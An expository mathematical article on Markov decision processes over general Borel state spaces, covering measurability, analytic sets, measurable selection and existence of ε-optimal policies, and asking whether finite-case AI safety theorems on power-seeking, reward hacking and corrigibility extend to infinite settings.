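# Markov decision processes on general state spaces: measurability, missing optimal policies, and which safety theorems carry over from the finite case

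## From finite to general state spaces: the model and the questions to ask

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Operations researchers use MDPs for inventory control and pricing. MDPs are also the standard formal model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward.

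Researchers in AI safety have used MDPs to prove theorems about whether optimal agents tend to acquire power, when a flawed reward function leads to bad behaviour, and whether an agent will let people switch it off. Most of these theorems assume finitely many states and actions. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to choose actions, usually involves larger sets of states and actions, such as camera images, joint torques, or text that grows with every step. Some of the finite theory carries over to these settings almost word for word, some carries over under extra conditions, and some fails. Sorting a theorem into one of these groups starts with the finite theory and the exact places where it depends on finiteness.

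### The finite model and its main theorem

A finite MDP consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s,a), a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value. A policy is a rule that gives a distribution over actions, and it may depend on the whole history of states and actions so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, never on the time or the past. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and otherwise randomised. (Terms vary: some authors call stationary policies "memoryless" or "Markovian", and others keep "Markov" for policies that may also look at the clock.)

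V_π(s) denotes the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy π starting from state s. The value function V(s) is the supremum, or least upper bound, of V_π(s) over all policies. A policy π is optimal if V_π(s) = V(s) at every s, and ε-optimal if V_π(s) ≥ V(s) − ε at every s. These definitions don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

In a finite MDP one does, and it is as simple as anyone could hope: some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state at once. The value function also satisfies the Bellman equation,

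V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) ].

Szepesvári, in the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*, reasonably finds the result somewhat surprising, since the best policy might have depended on the starting state or required a long memory. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, give a machine-checked proof of the Bellman equation and of the existence of an optimal deterministic stationary policy.

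### Why the finite case is easy

Let T be the operation that takes a function f on the states and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with f in place of V. Suppose two functions f and g differ by at most d at every state. Their expected values at the next state then also differ by at most d. Discounting shrinks this gap to at most γd, and taking the maximum over actions cannot widen it. Tf and Tg therefore differ by at most γd at every state, which makes T a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one function satisfies Tf = f, and repeatedly applying T to any starting function converges to it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, applying T 44 times to the zero function is enough to come within 0.1 of this solution at every state.

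We next construct a policy that is optimal among stationary policies. Let W(s) be the supremum of the values that stationary policies achieve from s. Each stationary policy π has its own one-step operation T_π, which averages over the policy's actions instead of maximising over all actions as T does, and V_π is the fixed point of T_π. For every such π, V_π ≤ W, so V_π = T_π V_π ≤ T_π W ≤ TW. Taking the supremum over π gives W ≤ TW. Now let π be the stationary policy that chooses, in each state, an action attaining the maximum in TW. Then T_π W = TW ≥ W. Applying T_π repeatedly to W preserves the inequality and converges to V_π, so V_π ≥ W. Since π is stationary, V_π ≤ W as well, and so V_π = W.

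Finiteness matters here in three ways. With finitely many actions, some action always attains the maximum. Any assignment of actions to states is a policy, so there is no need to check that the choices form a measurable function. A finite table of rewards is bounded, so no value is infinite.

### Occupancy measures

The argument so far compares stationary policies only with each other. To bring in policies with memory, Szepesvári uses the occupancy measure, the discounted expected amount of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

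μ_π(s,a) = Σₜ γ^t · Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a).

The entries of the occupancy measure μ_π sum to 1/(1−γ). The expected discounted reward of a policy π is the sum of r(s,a) μ_π(s,a) over all state-action pairs, which is an inner product of two vectors, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected discounted reward under every reward function. Every policy, even one that depends on the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. That stationary policy takes action a in state s with probability μ_π(s,a) / μ_π(s), where μ_π(s) is the expected discounted time spent in s.

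*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) works through an example with one state, where action a₁ returns to the state and action a₂ ends the episode. A policy that plays a₁ once and then a₂ has to remember whether it has already moved. Its occupancy is 1 on a₁ and γ on a₂, so the matching stationary policy plays a₁ with probability 1/(1+γ) and a₂ with probability γ/(1+γ). A short calculation shows that this stationary policy has the same occupancy. Memory therefore gains nothing in expected reward from any given start, and W = V, which completes the proof of the finite theorem.

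The equivalence has two limits that matter later. First, it does not preserve the distribution over trajectories. In the example, the original policy always stops after two actions, while its stationary counterpart stops after a random number of actions with no upper limit. A safety claim about expected discounted reward therefore carries over from one policy to the other, but a claim that the agent always halts by the second step does not. Second, the stationary counterpart depends on where the process starts. Suppose state A leads to state B, where the agent can collect 1 or 0 at every step forever. If a policy collects 1 when it began in A and 0 when it began in B, no single stationary policy matches it from both starts, because a stationary policy chooses actions in B the same way regardless of the starting state.

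### Replacing sums by integrals

On a general state space the sum in the Bellman equation becomes an integral and the maximum becomes a supremum:

V(s) = supₐ [ r(s,a) + γ ∫ V(s′) P(ds′ | s,a) ].

An integral is defined only for measurable functions, roughly those whose level sets have a well-defined probability, so we must specify which sets of states and actions are measurable. The usual choice is to make both spaces Borel spaces. A Borel space is a Borel subset of a complete separable metric space, and the Borel sets are those we can generate from the open sets by repeatedly taking countable unions, countable intersections and complements. Euclidean space is a Borel space, as is any countable set.

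The table of transition probabilities becomes a transition kernel. For each state-action pair (s,a), the kernel gives a probability distribution P(· | s,a) over next states, and for each Borel set B, P(B | s,a) is a measurable function of (s,a). A simulator that computes s′ = g(s,a) and adds Gaussian noise defines such a kernel whenever g is measurable. A policy is also a sequence of kernels, one for each time step, that map the history so far to a distribution over actions. This rules out non-measurable functions from states to actions, a restriction that doesn't arise in the finite case. *On Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces and an Average Cost Criterion* (Yu, 2019) sets up the model in this form.

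A policy and a transition kernel describe one step at a time, but expected discounted reward depends on an infinite history. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem combines the one-step distributions into a single distribution over infinite histories. Even a finite MDP relies on it, since two states are enough to give uncountably many infinite histories. Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, states the theorem for measurable spaces X₀, X₁, X₂, … and, for each n, a kernel that gives the distribution of the next point in Xₙ₊₁ from the path through X₀, …, Xₙ. For each starting point, exactly one probability distribution over infinite paths agrees with the kernels on every finite stretch. In an MDP, the spaces alternate between states and actions, and the kernels alternate between the policy and the dynamics.

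The proof first assigns probabilities to events that concern only finitely many steps, which the kernels determine directly. To extend these to all events, it is enough to show that the probabilities tend to zero along any shrinking sequence of such events whose intersection is empty. Suppose instead that the probabilities all stay above some ε > 0. Then some first step x₁ keeps all the conditional probabilities at or above ε, after it some second step x₂ does the same, and so on. The path x₁, x₂, … lies in every event of the sequence, so the intersection is not empty, a contradiction. The proof uses no topology, so the theorem holds for arbitrary measurable spaces, and Marion has formalised it in the proof assistant Lean. The most general theory of MDPs admits policies that are measurable only in a wider sense than Borel's. Yu points out that the existence of a unique distribution over histories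 then does not follow immediately from Ionescu-Tulcea, but a related result proves it.

The distribution over histories defines an occupancy measure, as in the finite case. This measure assigns to each set of states and set of actions the expected discounted number of visits, and a policy's value is the integral of the reward against it. Laroche and colleagues prove that for any policy, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, provided the measure is σ-finite (the space splits into countably many pieces of finite measure), which always holds when γ < 1. The ratio μ_π(s,a) / μ_π(s) becomes a Radon–Nikodym derivative, the density of one measure with respect to another. One can choose these densities to form a kernel on Borel spaces, but not always on arbitrary measurable spaces, which is another reason to work with Borel spaces.

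The contraction argument also carries over to general state spaces for bounded functions. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in Lean, covers both settings. In the finite setting, the Bellman operator takes a maximum over a nonempty finite set of actions. For general state spaces, the library includes contraction results for bounded value functions, provided that the dynamics form a kernel, the reward is measurable and γ is below 1.

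Outside the finite case, a maximising action may not exist. Szepesvári's counterexample has one state and actions a = 1, 2, 3, …, with reward 1 − 1/a. The optimal value is 1/(1−γ), but no policy attains it because every action earns strictly less than 1. Always playing action a falls short by 1/(a(1−γ)), so with γ = 0.9 any action from 100 upwards is 0.1-optimal. Laroche and colleagues remark in passing that an optimal deterministic stationary policy always exists. This is true for finite MDPs, but the example shows that it is false at the generality of their own definitions. Their occupancy theorem does not depend on the remark.

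### How deep reinforcement learning leaves the finite setting

Continuous observations and actions are the most obvious departure from the finite case. A robot arm, for example, has real-valued joint angles and torques. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) assumes a Borel state space, a compact metric action space and a bounded Borel reward, which are typical assumptions for such problems.

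In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the state is a history, namely the formal proof written so far, and each action appends one proof command. Without a cap on length, the state space is infinite but countable. Integrals over a countable set are sums, so measurability restrictions are unnecessary, as the textbook appendix *Measure Theoretic Issues* explains. A maximum may still fail to exist if infinitely many commands are available, as in the earlier example of 1 − 1/a.

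Even a small problem can lead to an infinite state space when its states are hidden. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations that depend on the state, but not the state itself. A standard approach is to treat the agent's belief, its probability distribution over hidden states, as the state of a new MDP. With two hidden states, the belief is given by a number between 0 and 1, so even a finite POMDP becomes an MDP with a continuum of states. Borel spaces are general enough to include these belief spaces, because the probability distributions on a Borel space themselves form a Borel space.

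Every simulated task is, strictly speaking, finite because computers store numbers in finitely many bits, so the existence theorem applies. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, texts of 1,000 tokens already give 10^5000 states, and any bound that grows with the number of states is useless at that size. Rounding inside a robot's computer also does not make the physical world around the robot finite.

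### Five questions for a finite theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) both explicitly assume finite state and action spaces. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an impossibility result on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. That result covers any finite POMDP, so it already involves a continuum of beliefs. Whether a theorem of this kind holds in a larger setting depends on the answers to five questions, taken in order.

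1. Is the value function measurable? If it is not, the integral in the Bellman equation has no meaning. Borel measurable rewards and dynamics do not guarantee a Borel measurable value function.
2. Does some policy attain the value function? Where none does, a theorem about what optimal policies do is a theorem about an empty set, and only a version for ε-optimal policies has any content.
3. Does a stationary policy suffice? Occupancy measures settle this for one starting distribution at a time. A single stationary policy that does well from every state is a stronger requirement, and many safety theorems consider stationary policies alone.
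4. Does the training task meet the conditions? Positive answers to the second and third questions usually rest on assumptions such as compact action sets and continuous dynamics, which someone has to check against the actual environment.
5. Where else does the theorem's proof use finiteness? An optimal stationary policy may exist and the theorem may still fail, because its proof counts policies, permutes states or treats a reward function as a vector with finitely many coordinates. Skalse and colleagues, for instance, place every policy in a Euclidean space with one dimension for each state-action pair, and on a continuous state space no such finite-dimensional space exists.

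## Checking that the Bellman equation is well defined: why measurable selection is needed

The first of the five questions is whether the value function is measurable, since otherwise the integral in the Bellman equation is undefined. Measurability can fail even in a problem with two decisions and one reward. Bertsekas (2012) works through this example in terms of costs in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*.

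### Two decisions and one reward

In the reward version, states and actions are real numbers. The agent starts in state s₀ and picks action a₀, and the environment draws s₁ from P(· | s₀,a₀). The agent then picks a₁ and receives the reward g(s₁,a₁), where g is a bounded function. A policy is a pair of functions (π₀, π₁) from states to actions, and its expected reward is

V_π(s₀) = ∫ g(s₁, π₁(s₁)) P(ds₁ | s₀, π₀(s₀)).

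Dynamic programming solves the problem backwards. It first finds the best achievable reward in each second-stage state, then the best first action given those numbers:

V₁(s₁) = supₐ g(s₁,a)

V₀(s₀) = supₐ ∫ V₁(s₁) P(ds₁ | s₀,a).

The method is correct if V₀ equals the value function V, the supremum of V_π over all policies. The informal proof is a chain of equalities:

(1) V(s₀) = sup_π₀ sup_π₁ ∫ g(s₁, π₁(s₁)) P(ds₁ | s₀, π₀(s₀))

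(2) = sup_π₀ ∫ [ supₐ g(s₁,a) ] P(ds₁ | s₀, π₀(s₀))

(3) = sup_π₀ ∫ V₁(s₁) P(ds₁ | s₀, π₀(s₀))

(4) = supₐ ∫ V₁(s₁) P(ds₁ | s₀,a) = V₀(s₀).

Line (3) only substitutes the definition of V₁. Line (4) causes no problem because, for a given s₀, the function π₀ matters only through the action π₀(s₀). The derivation can fail in two places. Line (2) integrates supₐ g(s₁,a), which must be measurable for the integral to exist, and the step from (1) to (2) exchanges a supremum with an integral.

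Half of that exchange is free. Whatever π₁ is, g(s₁, π₁(s₁)) ≤ V₁(s₁), so (1) is at most (2). For the other half we need, for each ε > 0, a single function π₁ with

g(s₁, π₁(s₁)) ≥ V₁(s₁) − ε at every s₁.

Integrating both sides then shows that (1) is at least (2) minus ε. For the integral in (1) to exist, π₁ must be measurable. Picking a near-best action in each state separately is therefore not enough, because the resulting function may not be measurable. Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, explain that the restrictions on policies must be strict enough for expected rewards to make sense and loose enough to leave a policy that comes close to the supremum. Measurable selection is the task of finding such a policy.

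### When next-state distributions have countable support

If each distribution P(· | s,a) puts all its probability on countably many states, every integral in the chain is a sum, so neither V₁ nor π₁ needs to be measurable. Choosing a near-best action in each state then gives a valid policy, and both doubtful steps hold.

This covers more than countable state spaces, because the countable set of possible next states may differ between state-action pairs. Deterministic dynamics on a continuum qualify because each state-action pair has only one possible next state. The belief MDP of a finite POMDP also qualifies, because the current belief and action lead to one new belief for each of finitely many observations. The policies must be deterministic, however, because sampling actions from a Gaussian distribution, as many deep reinforcement learning algorithms do, brings back an integral over a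 continuum.

Backward induction can give the wrong value when rewards are unbounded, even in the countable case. In an example from Shreve and Bertsekas, stated here in reward form, the agent first receives −w, where w is a random positive integer that equals k with probability proportional to 1/k². It then chooses any real number a and receives a. The expectation of w is infinite because the sum of k · 1/k² diverges, so every policy has expected total reward −∞. Backward induction gives +∞ instead, because the second stage has value supₐ a = +∞ and adding this to any finite −w still gives +∞. Such infinities cannot arise with bounded rewards and finitely many stages.

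### Why the supremum need not be Borel measurable

To see whether V₁ is Borel measurable, look at the states where it exceeds a number c. A supremum exceeds c exactly when some member of the set exceeds c, so

{ s : V₁(s) > c } = { s : g(s,a) > c for some a }.

The right-hand side is the projection onto the state axis of the set of pairs (s,a) with g(s,a) > c. If g is Borel measurable, that set of pairs is a Borel set. (The strict inequality matters: in the earlier example with rewards 1 − 1/a, the supremum is at least 1 but no single reward is.)

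The projection is also the union, over all actions a, of the sets { s : g(s,a) > c }. Each of these sets is Borel, so with countably many actions their union is Borel and V₁ is Borel measurable. So is the near-best policy that takes the first action, in some fixed numbering, that comes within ε of V₁(s). This argument covers any task with a finite list of actions, such as a video game with a few buttons, however complicated its states are. With a continuum of actions the union is uncountable, and an uncountable union of Borel sets need not be Borel.

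In 1905 Henri Lebesgue published an incorrect proof that projections of Borel sets in the plane are Borel. The Universe of Discourse (2020), a mathematics blog, traces the error to his assumption that if sets A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … have intersection A, then the intersection of their projections is the projection of A. The strips 0 < y < 1/n are a counterexample. Each strip projects onto the whole x-axis, but the intersection of the strips is empty, so its projection is empty too.

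Mikhail Suslin found the error about a decade later. He showed that even a countable intersection of open sets can have a projection that is not Borel. Since the projection of an open set is open, the failure in that case comes entirely from taking the intersection.

### Blackwell's example

David Blackwell turned this fact into a decision problem in 1965, and Light (2023) restates it in terms of rewards in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*. States and actions are numbers in [0,1]. Take a Borel set B in the unit square whose projection D onto the state axis is not Borel, and let the reward r(s,a) be 1 if (s,a) lies in B and 0 otherwise. Applying the Bellman operator T to the zero function gives supₐ r(s,a), which is 1 on D and 0 elsewhere. Value iteration starting from zero therefore produces a function that is not Borel measurable at its first step.

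A set that Luzin discovered makes the example concrete. Every irrational number s between 0 and 1 has a unique continued fraction

s = 1/(d₁ + 1/(d₂ + 1/(d₃ + …)))

whose digits d₁, d₂, d₃, … are positive integers. Let D contain those s whose digits have an infinite subsequence in which each term divides the next. Luzin proved that D is not Borel. An action can name a subsequence: every a in (0,1] has exactly one binary expansion with infinitely many ones, and the positions of the ones mark the digits to keep. The reward is 1 if each kept digit divides the next, and 0 otherwise (a = 0 and rational s also earn 0). Checking one proposed subsequence means checking countably many divisibility conditions, so B is a Borel set. To decide whether some subsequence works, however, we have to search through uncountably many.

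Suppose also that the next state is uniformly distributed on [0,1], whatever the agent does. Almost every number has infinitely many 1s among its continued-fraction digits, and the subsequence of those 1s earns the reward, so D has probability 1. The agent can then expect a reward of 1 at every step after the first, and

V(s) = 1 + γ/(1−γ) for s in D, and V(s) = γ/(1−γ) otherwise.

With γ = 0.9 these values are 10 and 9. The value function is not Borel measurable, although the rewards and the dynamics are.

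Measurability also restricts policies. The rule "keep all the 1s" is Borel measurable and optimal at almost every state, but no Borel measurable policy is ε-optimal at every state for any ε below 1. If one were, its expected immediate reward would be a Borel measurable function of the starting state. This function would be zero outside D, where no action earns anything, and at least 1 − ε on D. The set where it is positive would then have to be Borel, but that set is D, which is not Borel.

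Shreve and Bertsekas cite another of Blackwell's examples for the same general point. They object to settling for policies that work from almost every starting state, because "almost every" is relative to a particular distribution of starting states, which in practice may be unknown or may change.

### Analytic sets

We can fix this problem by enlarging the class of sets just enough to make it closed under projection. A subset of a Borel space Y is analytic if it is the projection onto Y of a Borel subset of Y × Z, for some Borel space Z. Every Borel set is analytic. Projecting an analytic set gives another analytic set, because two projections in a row amount to a single projection of the original Borel set.

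Countable unions and intersections of analytic sets are analytic, but complements need not be. By another theorem of Suslin's, a set is Borel if both it and its complement are analytic. Luzin's D is analytic but not Borel, so its complement is not analytic.

A larger class of sets is useful only if its sets have well-defined probabilities. Analytic sets do, because they are universally measurable. A set E is universally measurable if, for every Borel probability distribution p, there is a Borel set, which may depend on p, that differs from E only within a set of p-probability zero. The probability of E under p is then the probability of that Borel set.

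The proof that analytic sets are measurable approximates them from inside by compact sets. Every nonempty analytic set A is the image, under a continuous function, of the space of infinite sequences of positive integers. Fix a distribution p and ε > 0, and let the outer probability of a set be the infimum of p over Borel sets that contain it. If we cap the first entry of the sequences at a large enough number k₁, the outer probability of the image falls by at most ε/2. A suitable cap k₂ on the second entry lowers it by at most a further ε/4, and so on. The sequences that satisfy all the caps form a compact set, so their image is a compact subset of A, and its probability is within ε of A's outer probability. Since ε was arbitrary, compact sets approximate A from inside as closely as Borel sets do from outside, which makes A measurable for p. This argument uses Lebesgue's exchange of images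 with decreasing intersections, which is valid here because compactness rules out the vanishing strips.

### Functions that survive the Bellman operator

A function f is upper semianalytic if { f > c } is an analytic set for every number c. Borel measurable functions are upper semianalytic, and upper semianalytic functions are universally measurable, so bounded ones have an integral against any Borel probability distribution. Sources that minimise costs use lower semianalytic functions instead, which are defined with { f < c } in place of { f > c }. Bertsekas and Shreve point out in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, in cost form, that every such function is a partial optimum of some Borel measurable function. A smaller class therefore could not contain all the value functions that Borel rewards produce.

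The Bellman operator integrates a function over the next state, discounts the result, adds the reward and takes a supremum over actions. Each operation keeps bounded functions in the class:

- **Supremum over actions.** The set { s : supₐ f(s,a) > c } is the projection of the analytic set { f > c }, hence analytic.
- **Addition and discounting.** The sum f + h exceeds c exactly when some rational number q satisfies f > q and h > c − q. There are countably many rationals, so { f + h > c } is a countable union of analytic sets. Multiplying by γ only rescales the thresholds.
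- **Integration against a Borel kernel.** If A is analytic, the distributions p with p(A) > c form an analytic set in the space of distributions, as Yu (2022), in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*, recalls. The kernel maps each pair (s,a) to a distribution in a Borel measurable way, and pulling an analytic set back through a Borel measurable map gives an analytic set. So P(A | s,a) is an upper semianalytic function of (s,a). For a general bounded f, we cut f into thin horizontal layers, each a multiple of the indicator of an analytic set, and add up their integrals.

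The last step requires the transition kernel to be Borel measurable. If the kernel is only universally measurable, the integral is still universally measurable but may not be upper semianalytic, and the next supremum over actions may then not be measurable.

The list does not include minimisation. Minimisation turns sets of the form { f > c } into complements of analytic sets, and the argument no longer applies when maxima and minima alternate. For a class of minimax problems, in which a controller plays against an opponent, Yu obtains measurable near-optimal policies by assuming analytic determinacy, an extra axiom of set theory. The general selection result behind that argument cannot be proved from the standard axioms alone. Safety theorems about worst-case performance against an adversary therefore have to be checked separately.

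### Selecting the actions

V₁ is now measurable, which settles the first doubtful step in the chain. The second step needs a measurable policy that comes within ε of the supremum in every state. To find one, we use a theorem that Shreve and Bertsekas trace to both Jankov and von Neumann. If A is an analytic set of pairs (s, a), the theorem gives a function φ, defined on the projection of A onto the state space, such that (s, φ(s)) lies in A for every s in that projection. This φ is measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets (the smallest collection that contains them and is closed under complements and countable unions), so it is universally measurable.

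The proof selects an action for each state by a fixed rule. The set A is the continuous image of the space of sequences of nonnegative integers. For a state s in the projection, the sequences that map to pairs with first coordinate s form a nonempty closed set. The rule takes the smallest possible first entry, then the smallest second entry compatible with it, and so on. Because the set is closed, it contains the resulting sequence, which therefore maps to a pair (s,a), and we define φ(s) = a. For any given sequence, the set of states whose chosen sequence comes before it in dictionary order is analytic, so φ has the required measurability.

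Shreve and Bertsekas go from here to a near-maximising action by cutting the range of the supremum into bands of height ε. Restated for rewards, let f(s,a) be a bounded upper semianalytic function and f*(s) its supremum over a. For each integer k, the set of pairs with f(s,a) > kε is analytic, so the theorem supplies a function φₖ that picks such an action wherever one exists. Now use φₖ at the states where kε < f*(s) ≤ (k+1)ε. The action chosen there satisfies

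f(s, φₖ(s)) > kε ≥ f*(s) − ε.

The bands are differences of analytic sets, so gluing the φₖ together gives a measurable function. It comes within ε of the supremum at every state.

To select an action that attains the supremum wherever one exists, we treat the target value b as an extra variable. The triples (s,a,b) with f(s,a) ≥ b form an analytic set, so there is a measurable function ρ(s,b) that picks an action a with f(s,a) ≥ b whenever one exists. Setting b = f*(s) gives the policy φ(s) = ρ(s, f*(s)), which attains the supremum at every state where some action does. At the remaining states we can use the ε-maximising action.

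The theory uses universally measurable policies because this last construction composes two functions. Each is measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets, but their composition may fall outside that class. Compositions of universally measurable functions remain universally measurable. Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin had worked with the smaller class in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Dynamic Programming*. They proved that the best expected reward in n moves is Tⁿ applied to the zero function, and that ε-optimal strategies exist within that class.

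The selection theorem turns the informal chain into a proof. It lets us choose π₁ within ε/2 of the supremum defining V₁, and π₀ within ε/2 of the one defining V₀. The policy (π₀, π₁) then has expected reward at least V₀(s₀) − ε from every s₀, so V = V₀. For a problem with N stages, Bertsekas allows an error of ε/N at each stage and adds the errors.

### The discounted problem

Suppose the state and action spaces are Borel, the transition kernel is Borel, the reward is bounded and Borel measurable, and the discount factor γ is below 1. Bertsekas and Shreve's main result for this case is that the value function is upper semianalytic and satisfies the Bellman equation, and that for every ε > 0 some universally measurable, deterministic stationary policy is ε-optimal. The rewards and dynamics need not be continuous, and the action space need not be compact. Their book *Stochastic Optimal Control*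 gives the full development, and Light gives a short proof that resembles the proof for the finite case.

The operator T is a contraction that maps bounded upper semianalytic functions to bounded upper semianalytic functions. This class of functions is closed under uniform limits, so by Banach's theorem T has exactly one fixed point W in the class. It remains to show that W = V.

We first show that V ≤ W. If rewards never exceed M in absolute value, the constant y = M/(1−γ) is an upper bound for V. A policy's value is its expected first reward plus γ times the expected value of what follows, and that later value is at most y. So every policy has value at most Ty, and V ≤ Ty. Repeating the argument gives V ≤ Tⁿy for every n, and Tⁿy converges to W. We cannot integrate V until we know that it is measurable, but this argument integrates only y, Ty, T²y and so on.

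For the other direction, the selection theorem provides a stationary policy λ whose action in each state comes within (1−γ)ε of the supremum in TW. Since TW = W, the policy's one-step operator T_λ satisfies T_λ W ≥ W − (1−γ)ε. Applying T_λ again gives

T_λ² W ≥ T_λ(W − ε) = T_λ W − γε ≥ W − (1−γ)ε − γε = W − ε,

and by induction every further application also stays above W − ε. The iterates converge to V_λ, so V_λ ≥ W − ε. Hence V ≥ W − ε for every ε, which gives V = W, and λ is ε-optimal. With γ = 0.9, an agent that loses at most 0.01 at each step in this sense loses at most 0.1 overall.

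Light's theorem assumes a selection that attains the supremum exactly, but the proof uses only a near-maximiser, which the selection theorem always supplies. If at every state some action attains the supremum in the Bellman equation, the exact selection λ satisfies T_λ V = V and is an optimal stationary policy. This holds in Luzin's example because a successful subsequence exists for every state in D and all actions have the same value outside D. That problem therefore has an optimal deterministic stationary policy, though not a Borel measurable one. The second of the five questions covers conditions that guarantee exact maximisers in general, such as compact action sets together with continuity.

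Yu (2020), in *Average Cost Optimality Inequality for Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces*, gives a version that also allows some unbounded rewards. It asks for a universally measurable weight function w ≥ 1 and constants c, b ≥ 0 and λ < 1 such that

|r(s,a)| ≤ c·w(s) and ∫ w(s′) P(ds′ | s,a) ≤ λw(s) + b

for all states and actions. The reward may then grow with w, provided that the dynamics tend to bring w back down when it is large. For a penalty on squared distance from a target, for example, w can be one plus the squared distance if the system drifts back towards the target under every action. The Bellman equation again holds, V is its only solution among upper semianalytic functions that grow no faster than a multiple of w, and ε-optimal deterministic stationary policies exist. Bounded rewards are the special case w = 1.

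Allowing universally measurable policies does not raise the value function. For problems with finitely many stages, Bertsekas and Shreve note that once the starting state is fixed, every universally measurable policy has a Borel measurable counterpart with the same expected reward, though the counterpart may depend on the starting state and on time. The larger class is needed only when a single policy must do well from every starting state, as the definition of ε-optimality requires.

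A neural network, by contrast, computes a continuous or at least Borel measurable function of its input, and a fixed architecture can represent only some of these functions. Bertsekas observes that the measurability of the backward recursion does not depend on which policies the agent may use. If we allow only linear or only continuous policies, the recursion still produces well-defined functions, and they equal the best value within the restricted class if the class contains a near-maximising policy at each stage. If it does not, the Bellman equation still has a solution, but policies in the class may be unable to achieve values close to it, and a safety theorem that treats a trained network as ε-optimal needs a separate argument for that assumption.

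## Choosing a measurability framework

Measurability is one of many possible restrictions on policies, and *Models with Restricted Policies*, a textbook chapter on dynamic programming, lists what any such restriction requires. There must be a class of admissible policies, a class of functions that contains the value of every admissible policy, and a subclass of those functions, possibly the whole class, that the Bellman operator T maps into itself. For each function f in the subclass and each ε > 0, a single admissible policy must come within ε of the supremum in Tf at every state. If both function classes are also closed under uniform limits, the contraction argument for discounted problems works almost unchanged.

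Borel functions paired with Borel policies fail this test, as Luzin's example shows. Each framework below gets around the failure at a different price.

| Framework | Assumes | Delivers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable support | Countably many possible next states for each state and action | Near-optimal policies from every start, with no measurability conditions | Excludes Gaussian noise and Gaussian policies |
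| Outer integrals | A probability distribution for each state and action | Correct backward induction over finitely many stages | Expectations no longer add up |
| Borel policies judged almost everywhere | Borel rewards and dynamics | Near-optimality from almost every start | The policy depends on the chosen distribution of starts |
| Continuity | Continuous rewards and dynamics | Borel policies that are near-optimal from every start | Someone has to check continuity in the actual task |
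| Universally measurable policies | Borel rewards and dynamics | Near-optimal policies from every start | Ordinary policy iteration can fail |

### Outer integrals

We can keep every function from states to actions as a policy if we use outer integrals, which are defined even for non-measurable functions. The outer integral of a nonnegative function f under a probability measure p is the infimum of ∫ g dp over all measurable functions g ≥ f. For a function that takes both signs, Shreve and Bertsekas subtract the outer integral of the negative part from that of the positive part. With bounded rewards, backward induction gives the optimal value over any finite number of stages.

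The drawback is that outer integrals are not additive. There is a set E in [0,1] such that both E and its complement have outer probability 1 under the uniform distribution. Suppose the state is uniform and a policy presses the left button on E and the right button elsewhere. It always presses exactly one button, yet it presses each with outer probability 1. If left earns 1 and right earns −1, the policy's value is 1 − 1 = 0. Adding 1 to both rewards raises the value to 2 instead of 1.

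This also weakens the infinite-horizon theory. Shreve and Bertsekas show that if two functions differ by at most d, the best general bound on the difference between their outer integrals is 2d. For rewards of both signs, the Bellman operator's guaranteed contraction factor is therefore 2γ instead of γ. At γ = 0.9 that factor is 1.8, so contraction is not guaranteed. A safety theorem about the probability of an event should not be stated in this framework, because an event and its complement can both have outer probability 1.

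### Near-optimality from almost every start

David Blackwell kept Borel policies but weakened the optimality requirement. Given a probability distribution p over starting states, a policy is (p,ε)-optimal if its expected reward is within ε of the value function at all starting states outside a set of p-probability zero. For Borel rewards and dynamics, a (p,ε)-optimal Borel policy exists for every p and every ε > 0.

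In Luzin's example, the rule "keep all the 1s" is (p,ε)-optimal when p is uniform, but it is not optimal at the state whose continued-fraction digits are 2, 4, 8, 16, .... Each digit divides the next, so keeping all of them earns the reward. Because there are no 1s to keep, the rule earns nothing at the first step. With γ = 0.9, its value from this state is 9, where 10 is possible. If p gives this state positive probability, we have to change the rule there. We can do this for countably many such states, but no Borel policy is near-optimal at all of them.

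In the discounted case, one can construct these Borel policies from universally measurable ones. Yu and Bertsekas (2013), in *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control*, point out that for any stationary universally measurable policy π and any distribution m over states, π is Borel measurable on some Borel set B with m(B) = 1. Let π be ε-optimal, and let m be its discounted state occupancy when the initial state is drawn from p, rescaled to total 1. Then replace π outside B with any fixed action. From p-almost every initial state, the original policy has probability zero of ever leaving B, so the replacement does not change the policy's value from those states. The new policy is Borel, stationary and (p,ε)-optimal.

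(p,ε)-optimality is enough for a theorem about expected reward under one fixed initial-state distribution, such as a simulator's reset distribution, but not for a theorem about every state or one meant to apply after that distribution shifts.

### Continuity

Continuity keeps every function in the recursion lower semicontinuous, and therefore Borel. A function f is lower semicontinuous if { f > c } is open for every c, so every continuous function is lower semicontinuous. Taking a supremum over actions preserves this property because the projection of an open set is open. A kernel is weakly continuous if the expected value of every bounded continuous function varies continuously with state and action. Integrating a bounded lower semicontinuous function against such a kernel also preserves lower semicontinuity.

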